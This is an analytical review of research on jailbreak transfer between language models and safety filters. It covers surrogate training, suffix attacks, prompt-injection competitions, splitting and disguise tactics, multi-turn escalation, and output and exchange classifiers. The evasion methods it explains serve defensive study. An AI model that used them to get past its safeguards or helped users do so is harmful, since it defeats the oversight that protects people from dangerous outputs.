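Linear filters show how similar boundaries lead to transfer. Suppose an attacker knows the weights of one filter and wants to get past a second one. As in the earlier example, both filters have 1,000 inputs and every weight has size 0.02. The attacker shifts each input by 0.1 in whichever direction lowers the first filter's score, which falls by 2. In the second filter, each shift lowers the score if the weight has the same sign as in the first filter, and raises it otherwise. If the signs agree for a share a of the inputs, the second score falls by

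εmn(2a − 1)

where ε is the size of the shift, m the size of the weights and n the number of inputs. With 90% agreement the second score falls by 1.6, enough for an input that scored 1.5 to pass. With 80% agreement it falls by only 1.2, and the filter still blocks the input. With 50% agreement, which is what chance would produce, the attack is no better than random noise.

At 80% agreement, a shift of 0.15 instead of 0.1 would lower the second score by 1.8. An attacker who can't see the target therefore has a reason to make a larger change than the first filter requires. The formula also suggests that a poor surrogate may be good enough even if its threshold is wrong, as long as most of its weights have the right signs.

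In a neural network, the gradient plays the role that the weights play in a linear model. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) summarises the earlier work on images. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues worked out which properties of the data lead to transfer between linear and quadratic models. In 2019, Demontis and colleagues argued that transfer depends on how similar the two models' gradients are and on how complex the models are.

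### Clues that predict the label but break easily

Two separately trained models may have similar gradients because, as Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019, different models tend to learn the same "non-robust features". These are patterns that help predict the label in ordinary data but that a small change can remove or reverse.

Suppose bored reviewers often mention a film's running time, so the word "minutes" is more common in negative reviews. A filter that treats the word as a sign of a negative review will make fewer mistakes on ordinary reviews. But a reviewer can write "two hours" instead of "120 minutes" without changing the opinion. Two filters with different designs may both learn this clue if they are trained on similar reviews, and the same edit will then mislead both. On this account, the filters are working as trained, but they have learned something true about their training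 data that has little to do with what people mean by a negative review.

If shared clues come from shared data, then changing the data should reduce transfer. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) roughly tests this with 150 language models trained on 25 different data mixtures. Even models with the same training differed in which jailbreaks worked on them. The study calculated a transfer ratio from the 10% of prompts to which one model in a pair was most vulnerable. The ratio averaged 0.931 for models trained on the same mixture and 0.918 for models trained on different ones. Changing the mixture therefore made little difference, although large collections of text may contain many of the same clues however they are mixed.

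### Do similar models fail on the same prompts?

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) is the largest test of the third explanation. It covers 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. The safeguard was the models' own refusal training, without a separate filter.

The researchers rewrote each of 313 harmful requests with 33 known jailbreak strategies, which gave 10,329 prompts. Each model answered every prompt ten times, for about two million answers in total. A judge, another language model with fixed instructions, scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful). They called a prompt's average score over the ten answers its strength, and its highest score its success.

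To compare two models, they used 10,000 harmless prompts. From each model's activations, the researchers took the list of numbers for the last token of each prompt, four fifths of the way through the model's layers, and found the 100 other prompts with the most similar lists. These are the prompt's nearest neighbours in that model. The similarity of two models f and f′ is

m(f, f′) = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

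where G contains every pair of a prompt and one of its neighbours in the first model, and G′ contains the same for the second. The formula divides the number of pairs that occur in both models by the number that occur in at least one. If the two models agree on 44 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, on average, the similarity is 44/156, or 0.28. If they agree on 59, it is 59/141, or 0.42. Two models that picked neighbours at random would agree on about one and score 0.005.

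The researchers then asked how well a prompt's strength on one model predicts whether it will succeed on another. They measured this with the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that a prompt that works on the second model was stronger on the first than a prompt that fails on the second. They averaged the two directions for each pair of models, so the 380 ordered pairs give 190 distinct results.

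Transfer was never weak between very similar models. But it was also strong between some dissimilar models, so a low similarity score doesn't guarantee safety. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, transfer rose more steadily with similarity. However, only six of the 20 models were that large. They form just 15 pairs, three of which match one 70-billion-parameter Llama model with another.

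The relationship between model similarity and transfer may be weaker than the method makes it look. Angell and colleagues chose the layer because it predicted transfer best. The area under the curve measures whether two models rank the prompts in the same order, not how many prompts work on both. Some strategies may also work better than others against every model, which would produce similar rankings even if the models' internals were not similar.

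### Making a surrogate more similar to its target

Similar models often share a developer and training data, so a correlation between similarity and transfer doesn't show that similarity causes transfer. Angell and colleagues therefore tried to increase the similarity themselves. They used three pairs of models from different families. In each pair, they trained one model, the surrogate, to imitate how the other, the target, answered 52,000 harmless instructions. They never sent the target a harmful request. To keep the surrogate's safety training intact, they mixed 5,120 of its own refusals into the training data.

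Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 when a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. Attacks also transferred better in all three pairs, including both the fixed set of prompts and new attacks developed on the surrogate. A provider that monitors only harmful queries wouldn't notice an attacker preparing a surrogate this way.

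The researchers changed only the surrogate, so the experiment is good evidence that this training increases transfer. It is weaker evidence that similarity is the reason, because the training also reinforced the surrogate's refusals. The transfer figure counts only prompts that are strong on the surrogate. If the training made the surrogate harder to break, those prompts would be stronger in general and might do better against any model.

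One could test this by training the surrogate on the answers of a third, unrelated model. If transfer to the original target rose just as much, similarity to the target couldn't be the explanation. The timing is also inconclusive, because similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, while transfer followed a different curve. Angell and colleagues think the curves differ because they measured similarity at a single layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model.

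### Changing the input or changing the internals

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argue that transfer depends on where the attacker makes the change. Their proof uses two networks that give the same output for every input but represent the inputs differently inside. The first network turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and computes its score as a weighted sum of them:

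f(x) = w·φ(x)

The second network uses the same numbers after a rotation. If Q is the matrix that undoes this rotation, the second network's internal list is Q⁻¹φ(x). Its weights are Qᵀw, where Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns swapped. Its score is

g(x) = (Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w·(QQ⁻¹φ(x)) = w·φ(x) = f(x)

When an attacker changes the input from x to x + d, the first network outputs f(x + d) and the second outputs g(x + d). These outputs are equal, so the attack transfers perfectly.

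Now suppose the attacker can add a list of numbers δ directly to the internal representation. The first network's score changes by w·δ. The second network's score becomes

(Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x) + δ) = f(x) + w·(Qδ)

so it changes by w·(Qδ) instead. The most effective δ of a given length points in the same direction as w. For that choice, the ratio of the second change to the first is

R = w·(Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

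where ‖w‖ is the length of w and θ is the angle between w and Qw. If Q is a random rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, then Qw points in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, and the cosine is close to zero. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is about

√(2/(πH))

Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters often have 4,096 internal dimensions, which gives 0.0125. An attack that lowers the first network's score by 2 would typically change the second's by 0.025, and would be as likely to raise it as lower it. Gupta and colleagues derive a bound that puts the chance of even a tenth of the effect carrying over, in either direction, at less than three in a billion.

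Suppose two networks each represent an input with two numbers, and one stores its evidence of harm in the first number while the other stores it in the second. An attacker who lowers the first number gets past the first network but leaves the second network's evidence of harm unchanged.

This is compatible with Angell and colleagues' finding that having similar representations is associated with transfer of text attacks. A rotation leaves all distances the same, so the two networks in the proof would have the same nearest neighbours and a similarity of 1. The neighbour measure therefore detects models that organise their inputs in the same way, even if they store the information in different places. An attack on the internals transfers only if the information is also in the same place.

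The first half of the proof is true by definition, because two identical functions must respond identically to the same input. Real models compute only roughly similar functions, and the proof doesn't show how similar they must be. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a random rotation. Much of the support for their argument therefore has to come from their experiments.

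Researchers trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Changes to the image worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers the researchers hadn't attacked. Changes to a classifier's internal numbers mostly failed on the others, with occasional exceptions at the first layer. For language models, the researchers optimised lists of numbers that replaced words at the model's input. These rarely worked on another model with the same number of dimensions, but they transferred consistently among 13 versions of a small Llama model that differed only in some later training. The internal lists of numbers in any two of these versions had a similarity above 0.9, where 1 means pointing in the same direction, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

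Rewording a text is a change to the input, so this kind of failed transfer gives a filter no protection against it.

### What a transferable suffix does

Ball and colleagues looked for properties that predict whether a suffix attack will transfer. Suffixes are short, apparently meaningless strings that a program finds by trial and error and adds to a request. For each of four models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, the team generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful questions, then tried every suffix on the other 99 questions, giving 990,000 combinations per model.

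Their analysis uses a "refusal direction", which earlier researchers had found inside language models. It is the average internal representation of harmful prompts minus the average for harmless prompts. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse less. Ball and colleagues measured how far each suffix moved a request against this direction:

push = a·v − a′·v

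Here v is the refusal direction, a is the representation of the request alone, and a′ is the representation of the request with the suffix.

The push predicted success on all four models. An increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2 and about 35 on Llama 2. A suffix was only slightly more likely to carry over to a question with a similar meaning, and this similarity explained less than 5% of the variation in every model. Movement at right angles to the refusal direction was also associated with success when the researchers considered it alone. After they accounted for the push, its effect was small, and it was positive on some models and negative on others.

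So a transferable suffix seems to weaken something general in the model, and works on questions that have little in common. That fits the idea of a shared internal representation, but most of this evidence concerns transfer between questions on the same model. The researchers tested transfer between models only for Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Suffixes from Llama, which is harder to break, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama, and the push again predicted their success. Too few of Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama to analyse.

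Rewording questions to bring them closer to the refusal direction made the suffixes less successful, as expected, but the effect was small, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) examined suffixes that fail to transfer. The suffix accounted for 63% of the total importance of the prompt's parts on the original model but only 35% on the target model, so the target responded mainly to the harmful request itself.

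### Images that fool only one model

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues unexpectedly found that images altered to attack some vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, almost never worked on others. Attacks transferred partially, and only between models that had started out identical and then trained on slightly different data, or between earlier and later versions of a single model. Transfer improved when the researchers attacked a larger group of models that closely resembled the target.

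Gupta and colleagues offer an explanation for why attacks that alter a picture tend not to transfer between models. In the models they studied, one network processes the picture and a component called a projector translates the result into numbers for the language model. Each developer trains a new projector, and no two of the models they compared had similar representations at that point. A changed picture therefore reaches the language model as a change to internal numbers, and changes of that kind are unlikely to transfer.

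Their own experiments support this. Text attacks that they developed on two vision-language models at a time transferred to some of 14 others, although a single attack's success rate ranged from 0 to 100% depending on the target. Attacks on the image representation also transferred if the researchers changed the representation after the projector, where an ordinary user has no access.

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports some image attacks that do transfer, so the 2024 failures don't prove that transfer is impossible.

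### From small toxicity classifiers to a guard model

Few of these experiments involve filters, but *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) tests whether attacks on small toxicity classifiers also fool Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter guard model. The classifiers are two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, each trained separately on Jigsaw, a set of comments people wrote on Wikipedia, and ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups.

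The attack used the classifiers' gradients to replace words. For example, replacing "observations" with "terms" made a classifier accept an insult that called someone's observations "consistent with those of most imbeciles". Between 33% and 69% of attempts succeeded, depending on the classifier and data set. The researchers then gave the successful texts to Llama Guard 2. For 1.8% to 3.1% of the Jigsaw texts and 8% to 15% of the ToxiGen texts, it judged the original correctly but misjudged the altered version.

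The low Jigsaw figures are weak evidence that Llama Guard 2 resists attack. It is designed to detect particular categories of harm that don't include ordinary rudeness, and it flagged only about 6.5% of the toxic Jigsaw comments before any attack, so an attack had few toxic comments to hide. The test set was also 92% harmless comments, and an attack on one of those succeeds only if the classifier then calls it toxic. The overall figure therefore mostly shows that the attacks didn't make Llama Guard 2 flag harmless comments.

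Among toxic texts, attacks transferred 19% and 26% of the time on Jigsaw and 31% and 42% of the time on ToxiGen. The Jigsaw percentages must be based on a few dozen comments at most, because Llama Guard 2 caught so few. On ToxiGen, an attack that used Llama Guard 2's own gradients succeeded 80% of the time. Most of the model's weaknesses on this data therefore seem to be specific to it, but an attacker who knew nothing about it could still have got a sizeable minority of toxic texts past it.

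Furniturewala and Zubiaga also tried three ways to protect the small classifiers. The first was to switch off the two attention heads (components that pass information between words) that they had identified as most involved in the errors. The second was adversarial training with gradient-based changes to the classifier's numerical representation of the words. The third was to add finished adversarial examples to the training data, one for every three ordinary texts. The table shows the share of attacked texts that each classifier then judged correctly, with its accuracy on ordinary texts in brackets.

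| Classifier and data | No defence | Two heads off | Gradient-based training | Added examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 0% (94.9%) | 66.0% (94.7%) | 42.7% (95.0%) | 65.8% (88.7%) |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 0% (94.5%) | 73.1% (93.9%) | 69.0% (94.9%) | 59.1% (83.6%) |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 0.2% (82.3%) | 29.1% (81.4%) | 35.0% (83.2%) | 45.3% (82.9%) |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 0% (86.2%) | 29.8% (85.5%) | 38.7% (86.9%) | 58.9% (86.5%) |

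The first column is close to zero because the test texts had already fooled the undefended classifier. The other columns show how many of these attacks fail after a change to the classifier. This again measures transfer, and new attacks built against the changed classifier could succeed much more often.

The accuracy on ordinary Jigsaw comments is also misleading, because a classifier that called every comment harmless would be right 92% of the time, more often than either classifier trained with added examples. Switching off two heads lowered accuracy on these comments by less than one percentage point. On a test set where half the comments were toxic, it lowered BERT's accuracy by 9.6 points and RoBERTa's by 19.5, because the models relied heavily on those heads to recognise toxic comments.

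Gradient-based training was unstable on Jigsaw, where BERT's result fell from 42.7% after the third pass through the data to 10.9% after the fourth. Training was stable on ToxiGen, where the added examples worked best and did not reduce accuracy on ordinary texts.

### Attacks travel from strong models to weak ones

The best recent data on transfer between leading models come from a public competition in prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them from 2025, and succeeded 8,648 times. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in most cases, leave no sign of it in the final answer. The organisers had asked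 companies to turn off their separate filters, so the results concern only the models themselves.

Afterwards the organisers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 276 attacks on Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models. The organisers published 95 of these attacks, evidently chosen because they had failed on all the closed models, so the published set doesn't show how often attacks on Qwen transfer.

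Transfer was common in the opposite direction. Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to attack, and the 44 attacks in the set that had beaten it worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. These rates are high, given that many attacks in the set failed when the organisers repeated them on the model they had originally beaten.

Differences in attack strength can explain this asymmetry. An attack strong enough to beat a robust model is likely to beat a weaker one too, while an attack that barely beats a weak model will probably fail on other models. Similarity between models can't explain the asymmetry, because Qwen is as similar to Claude as Claude is to Qwen. Ball and colleagues saw the same pattern between Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Dziemian and colleagues also suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions.

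They also found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which contributed to the analysis, suggests in its summary of the competition that such attacks may exploit weaknesses the models share. But a single participant wrote all 63, and participants could reuse an attack that had worked on one model against another, so some of the apparent transfer reflects what people chose to try.

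Because of this asymmetry, old attacks on weak models are a poor test of a strong filter. A weak filter is also poorly protected against attacks developed on a stronger one.

### What counts as a success

The measured transfer rate also depends on what researchers count as a successful attack. Suppose they take 100 attacks that worked on one model and try them on a second. The second model refuses 60, gives vague or useless answers to 30, and gives real help with 10. The transfer rate is 40% if every response other than a refusal counts as a success, but 10% if the answer must be both harmful and useful.

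Angell and colleagues found in their experiments that weaker judges often counted an answer as a successful jailbreak because it wasn't a refusal, even though it contained nothing harmful. This error is especially troublesome in studies of transfer because it can occur on both models. A garbled prompt may cause two models to produce rambling answers, and a lenient judge will then record a successful attack that transferred from the first to the second. Ball and colleagues found that their judge agreed with human ratings 98.65% of the time.

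The measured success rate also depends on the number of tries. If an attack has a 10% chance of working each time, it has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten tries. Angell and colleagues counted a prompt as successful on the target if the best of ten answers scored at least 0.5. This suits a study of the worst case, but the resulting rate isn't comparable to one from single tries, such as the competition's. For nearly one in five of their prompts, the ten answers included both the lowest and highest possible scores, so the result from a single answer would have depended on chance.

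## How does reshaping an answer get it past a filter?

An output classifier gives the same text the same score every time. Suppose a model writes the same answer in 1,000 exchanges, and the answer is innocent in 990 of them but the request gives it a harmful meaning in the other 10. The classifier must either block all 1,000, which would interrupt 99 innocent exchanges for every harmful one, or miss all 10. More training data or a larger classifier wouldn't help, because the 1,000 texts are identical.

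An output classifier can at best estimate the probability of harm given the answer, P(harm | answer), which is 1% for each of the 1,000 cases. A filter that also reads the request can estimate P(harm | request, answer), which could be close to 0 for the 990 harmless cases and close to 1 for the 10 harmful ones.

The filter for negative film reviews again gives a harmless example. A user asks the model to review a film as though it were a day's weather, and the model answers, "It rained all afternoon and the fog never lifted." Anyone who has read the request can tell that the review is negative, but the answer alone is an ordinary weather report.

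People who moderate human chat have the same problem. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) grouped messages from the gaming platform into 50-line conversations before labelling them, because the same message can be harmless in one conversation and part of grooming in another.

### A proof about answers read alone

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, proved a more extreme version of this limit. Suppose a company permits some texts and forbids others. For any forbidden text and any permitted one, there is a reversible rule that turns the first into the second, even if all it does is swap the two. A user who knows the rule could ask the model to apply it to its answer, and reverse it once the answer has passed the filter. The permitted text would then carry the forbidden content, so the company would have to forbid that text too. The same argument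 works for every permitted text, so a consistent filter that reads only answers must permit everything or nothing.

The proof assumes that the model can apply any reversible rule. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real models make mistakes, and that attackers usually don't know in advance which texts will pass. The proof also counts a text as forbidden if it could ever carry forbidden content, however rarely it does. In practice, a sentence about rain almost never hides another message, and a company can accept the small risk that it does. So the proof shows that output filtering can't guarantee that all forbidden content is blocked, but an output classifier can still catch most harmful answers that nobody has tried to hide.

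### Splitting and disguise

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported that testers had found two weaknesses in Anthropic's earlier system, which used one classifier to check requests and another to check answers.

One weakness let attackers split a harmful request into pieces, scatter them through a longer, harmless text, and ask the model to put them together. The input classifier processed all the pieces, but the request became recognisable only once the model had assembled it. Similarly, the toy filter for film reviews gives "disappointing" a weight of 1.0, but it would give no weight to fragments of the word in different sentences.

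The attacker exploited the other weakness by asking the model to disguise its answer, either by replacing the revealing words with innocent ones or by using metaphors. This disguise helps get past the output classifier, while splitting helps get past the input classifier, so an attacker who faces both may need to combine them.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that many disguised answers can be understood without the request, for example when the model writes its answer in a standard encoding. A classifier that sees only the output could learn to recognise these, but not answers whose meaning depends on something the user wrote in the request.

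### Conversations that look harmless one message at a time

An attacker can also spread a request over several messages. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes a filter that checks answers as they stream, gives as examples a conversation that escalates slowly and a role-play that drifts.

A filter that checks each message separately can miss an answer split across several messages. Suppose the toy filter gives "slow" a weight of 0.5, "flat" 0.6 and "overlong" 0.4. With the filter's constant of −0.7, three messages that each contain one of these words score −0.2, −0.1 and −0.3, so all three pass. A single message with all three words scores 0.8, and the filter flags it.

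The model's earlier answers can make the next request look even more innocent. A user might ask for a summary of a film's plot, then for three things a critic could mention, and then for a sharper version of the second. The last message contains no criticism of the film, because the criticism is in the model's previous answer. That answer may also have been mild enough to pass the filter.

Scoring the whole conversation would solve this problem but cause false positives. A long, friendly discussion of a film may contain "slow", "flat" and "overlong" by chance, and the toy filter would flag it. A filter for conversations therefore has to check whether the pieces belong together, rather than just add them up.

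Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested whether language models can do this. They define a split request as a series of requests that together achieve a harmful goal, although no single request does. They took 582 such series, each with 3 to 13 requests, from an earlier data set, and 583 harmless series for comparison. A language model then played an AI agent that carried out the requests one by one, and also made up the results of the agent's tools.

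The monitors, also language models, read these transcripts and scored how suspicious they were. Across 17 configurations, those that judged the agent's actions were good at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.95. But none was good at finding the point where the harm began. Pramod and colleagues counted a monitor's first flag as timely only if it came after the agent had committed to something harmful and no later than the step that achieved the goal, since an earlier flag interrupts an agent that has done nothing wrong yet and a later one comes too late to prevent the harm. In half of the cases, this window was 10 messages or shorter.

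Even the good result would not be enough for a chatbot with millions of users. Pramod and colleagues set the monitors' thresholds to allow false alarms on up to 10% of harmless transcripts, while Cunningham and colleagues set theirs to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. We can't tell from an area of 0.95 how many split requests a monitor would catch at the stricter setting.

### Cisco's tests of conversations

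*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study by the networking company Cisco, compared single prompts with conversations on a larger scale. It tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received the same 2,006 single prompts, or 30,090 in total. The study also included 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. These contained 6,986 attacks, an average of nearly five per conversation.

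The attackers' strategies included role-play, gradual escalation, ambiguity, and rephrasing a request after a refusal. The attack success rates of some of the models were:

| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
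| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

GPT-5.4 failed nine times as often in conversations as on single prompts. Grok 4.1 Fast failed about half as often in conversations when it reasoned before answering. Infosecurity Magazine mistakenly reported that reasoning made Grok fail more often.

The two tests used different sets of attacks, so the gap between the columns reflects the choice of attacks as well as the number of turns. Amazon's Nova models did much better in conversations than on single prompts, which would be hard to explain if the conversations had started from the same prompts and merely given the attacker more chances. Conley and Chang present their results as a comparison of models, not as a measurement of the effect of conversation itself.

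Small differences between models also mean little. Each model faced about 466 attacks in conversations. If the attacks were independent, the margin of error for Claude Opus 4.5 would be about 3 percentage points. But they came from only about 97 conversations, and if all the attacks in a conversation tended to succeed or fail together, the margin would be closer to 6 points. That is enough to cover most of the differences among the five Claude models, whose rates ranged from 11.16% to 16.20%.

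The gaps for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro are far larger than that. Cisco found a similar pattern in open models in 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*, attacks spread over a conversation succeeded between 25.86% and 92.78% of the time, two to ten times as often as single prompts.

Conley and Chang chose difficult prompts and tested the models without the filters companies add. Their figures therefore measure how often a model's own training fails over several turns, not how often harmful answers reach users. But a company that has tested its filter only on single messages can't assume the filter will catch these failures.

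### What disguise costs the attacker

A disguised answer is useful to an attacker only if it is still correct. A model may make more mistakes on a difficult problem when it also has to write in metaphors or substitute words.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, developed a way to measure this. It is hard to check whether a harmful answer is correct, so they used maths and biology questions with known answers and made models refuse them. In some tests they trained or instructed the model to refuse the subject, and in others they reworded harmless sums to mention dangerous objects. They then used jailbreaks to get the model to answer, and calculated the share of its ability that it had lost:

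tax = (B − J) / B

Here B is the share of questions the model answers correctly without any restriction or attack, and J is the share of correct answers among those it gives when jailbroken. Refusals don't count towards J, so the tax measures answer quality separately from the attack's success rate.

The eight kinds of attack varied widely in how much they reduced the models' accuracy, even when they were about equally good at preventing refusals. Filling the prompt with example dialogues had little effect on accuracy. Having another language model rephrase the request reduced accuracy in maths by up to 92%, though some of that loss may have occurred because the rephrasing changed the question.

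Cunningham and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model lost under two attacks that combined splitting with disguise. They tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctorate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The model normally got 74.2% right, but it got 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other, which are relative drops of 56% and 34%.

These percentages understate the damage, because each question has four possible answers and guessing would get 25% right. Without an attack, Claude Opus 4 scored 49.2 percentage points above guessing. One attack cut that margin to 7.3 points, and the other cut it by about half, to 24.

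A disguise that gets past a filter is less of a worry if it makes the model almost useless. The two attacks reduced the model's ability by different amounts, so the loss depends on the method. An attacker can choose the method that does the least damage, so the average loss gives defenders little reassurance. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that preserve more of the model's ability. Neither of their attacks used a disguise that depended on the request, which is the hardest kind for an output classifier to catch, so their results don't measure how much ability the model would lose with that kind.

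Jailbreaks reduce accuracy less in more capable models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of harmless science questions. They tried each jailbreak with ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the five, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% when it could think for as long as possible before answering.

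This is partly because stronger models are better at reading disguised questions. Claude Opus 4.5 could decode some that Haiku 4.5 could not, and how well a model decoded a question was a good predictor of whether it answered correctly. Longer attack prompts tended to cause larger losses. The average loss across all the models was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of reasoning, and 12.0% on a biology test that mostly requires recall.

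Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's filters, so the average performance loss includes many attacks that would fail anyway. But the strongest one, which an automated search produced, lowered Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2%. Zhu and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, conclude that a company should not count on this loss when it argues that a model is safe to release. In their preliminary test of a longer task, however, where the model worked as an agent, some of the jailbreaks caused an average loss of 40%, possibly because small errors add up over many steps.

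### Reading the request and the answer together

Anthropic's response to splitting and disguise is the exchange classifier, which first scores the request before the model answers, as an input classifier does. As the model writes, the classifier updates its score every few tokens, based on the request and everything the model has written so far. If the score crosses the threshold, the system stops the answer.

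The classifier stores its earlier calculations and, at each step, adds only those for the new text. Processing the whole conversation again each time would take a lot of computation.

Cunningham and colleagues expected an exchange classifier to help against both weaknesses. If an attacker splits a request into pieces, the model often has to reassemble them at the start of its answer, where the classifier can recognise the request. If the model disguises its answer, the request often contains an explanation of the disguise. In the weather example, the classifier would read the instruction to treat the film as weather before it read about the rain.

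The researchers built a classifier from Claude Haiku 3.5 and trained it to read requests. They then gave it the answers as well, which required no special training.

### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

To compare the two designs, Anthropic paid people to attack them. Participants received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to all of them. A language model graded each answer against a list of points taken from an unprotected model's answers. Cunningham and colleagues called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if at least six of the eight answers each earned at least half the points an unprotected model would.

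They counted queries only from participants who had more than 5% of their queries blocked, to exclude people using the free access for other purposes.

| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Model behind the filter | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per million queries | 18.7 | 8.8 |
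| Attacks that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Time to find those attacks | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |
| Refusal rate in first week of use | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Relative computing cost | 100 | 150 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the exchange classifier cut successful attacks by more than half. That is correct as a description of the rates, but two vulnerabilities are very few to base a rate on. If the exchange classifier had been no better than the older system, the expected number in 226,000 queries would have been

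226,000 × 13 / 695,000 ≈ 4.2

If vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of finding two or fewer:

e^(−4.2) × (1 + 4.2 + 4.2²/2) ≈ 0.21

So an exchange classifier that was no better than the older system would still have done this well about one time in five. That calculation treats the older system's rate as exact, but the 13 vulnerabilities were also partly due to chance, and allowing for this raises the figure to about one in four. A 95% confidence interval for the new rate runs from about a nineteenth of the old rate to about twice the old rate.

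Even this may be too precise, because the vulnerabilities are probably not independent. Someone who discovers a good method may submit several versions of it, so the 13 vulnerabilities may come from fewer than 13 methods.

The attacks that worked on all eight questions are no more conclusive. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would be expected to produce 1.3 of them, and the participants found one. It took 100 hours, compared with an average of 27 for the four earlier attacks, but this is a single case, and the participants reported their own hours.

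A later system, which also reads both sides of each exchange but screens it in two stages, had five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as the exchange classifier. With the two results combined, the chance of so few vulnerabilities without any real improvement falls to about 8%. But by then Anthropic had changed half of the questions and the rewards, and built the classifiers from newer models.

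### What else differed between the two systems

The older system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4. If Opus 4 was better at refusing harmful requests on its own, some of the improvement came from the model rather than the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the change of model probably mattered little, because earlier tests had shown that a system's resistance depends mainly on its classifiers. The change could also have put the exchange classifier at a disadvantage, since a more capable model is better at following complicated instructions to disguise its answers.

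The size of the classifiers may matter more. The older system used a smaller language model to read the answers, while the exchange classifier used a Haiku-sized one, which is why it cost 50% more to run. The comparison therefore changed two things at once, because the exchange classifier was larger and could also see the request. Testing a Haiku-sized classifier that reads only answers would separate the two effects.

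The classifier's larger size can't explain the whole result, because no classifier can tell identical answers apart from the answers alone. But the test didn't measure how many of the 13 vulnerabilities relied on disguises detectable only from the request. If most used disguises that a better output classifier could have recognised, the larger size may explain much of the result.

Both systems had the same refusal rate on WildChat, but the exchange classifier refused about half as many real queries in its first week, so it didn't achieve its result simply by blocking more. The real-query counts came from different weeks, though, so the traffic may have differed.

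### Does the classifier actually read the answer?

An independent study also supports having a classifier read both the request and the answer. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) asked how much the answer adds when a classifier already has the request. They gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models and had a language model judge whether each of the 41,944 answers complied with a malicious request.

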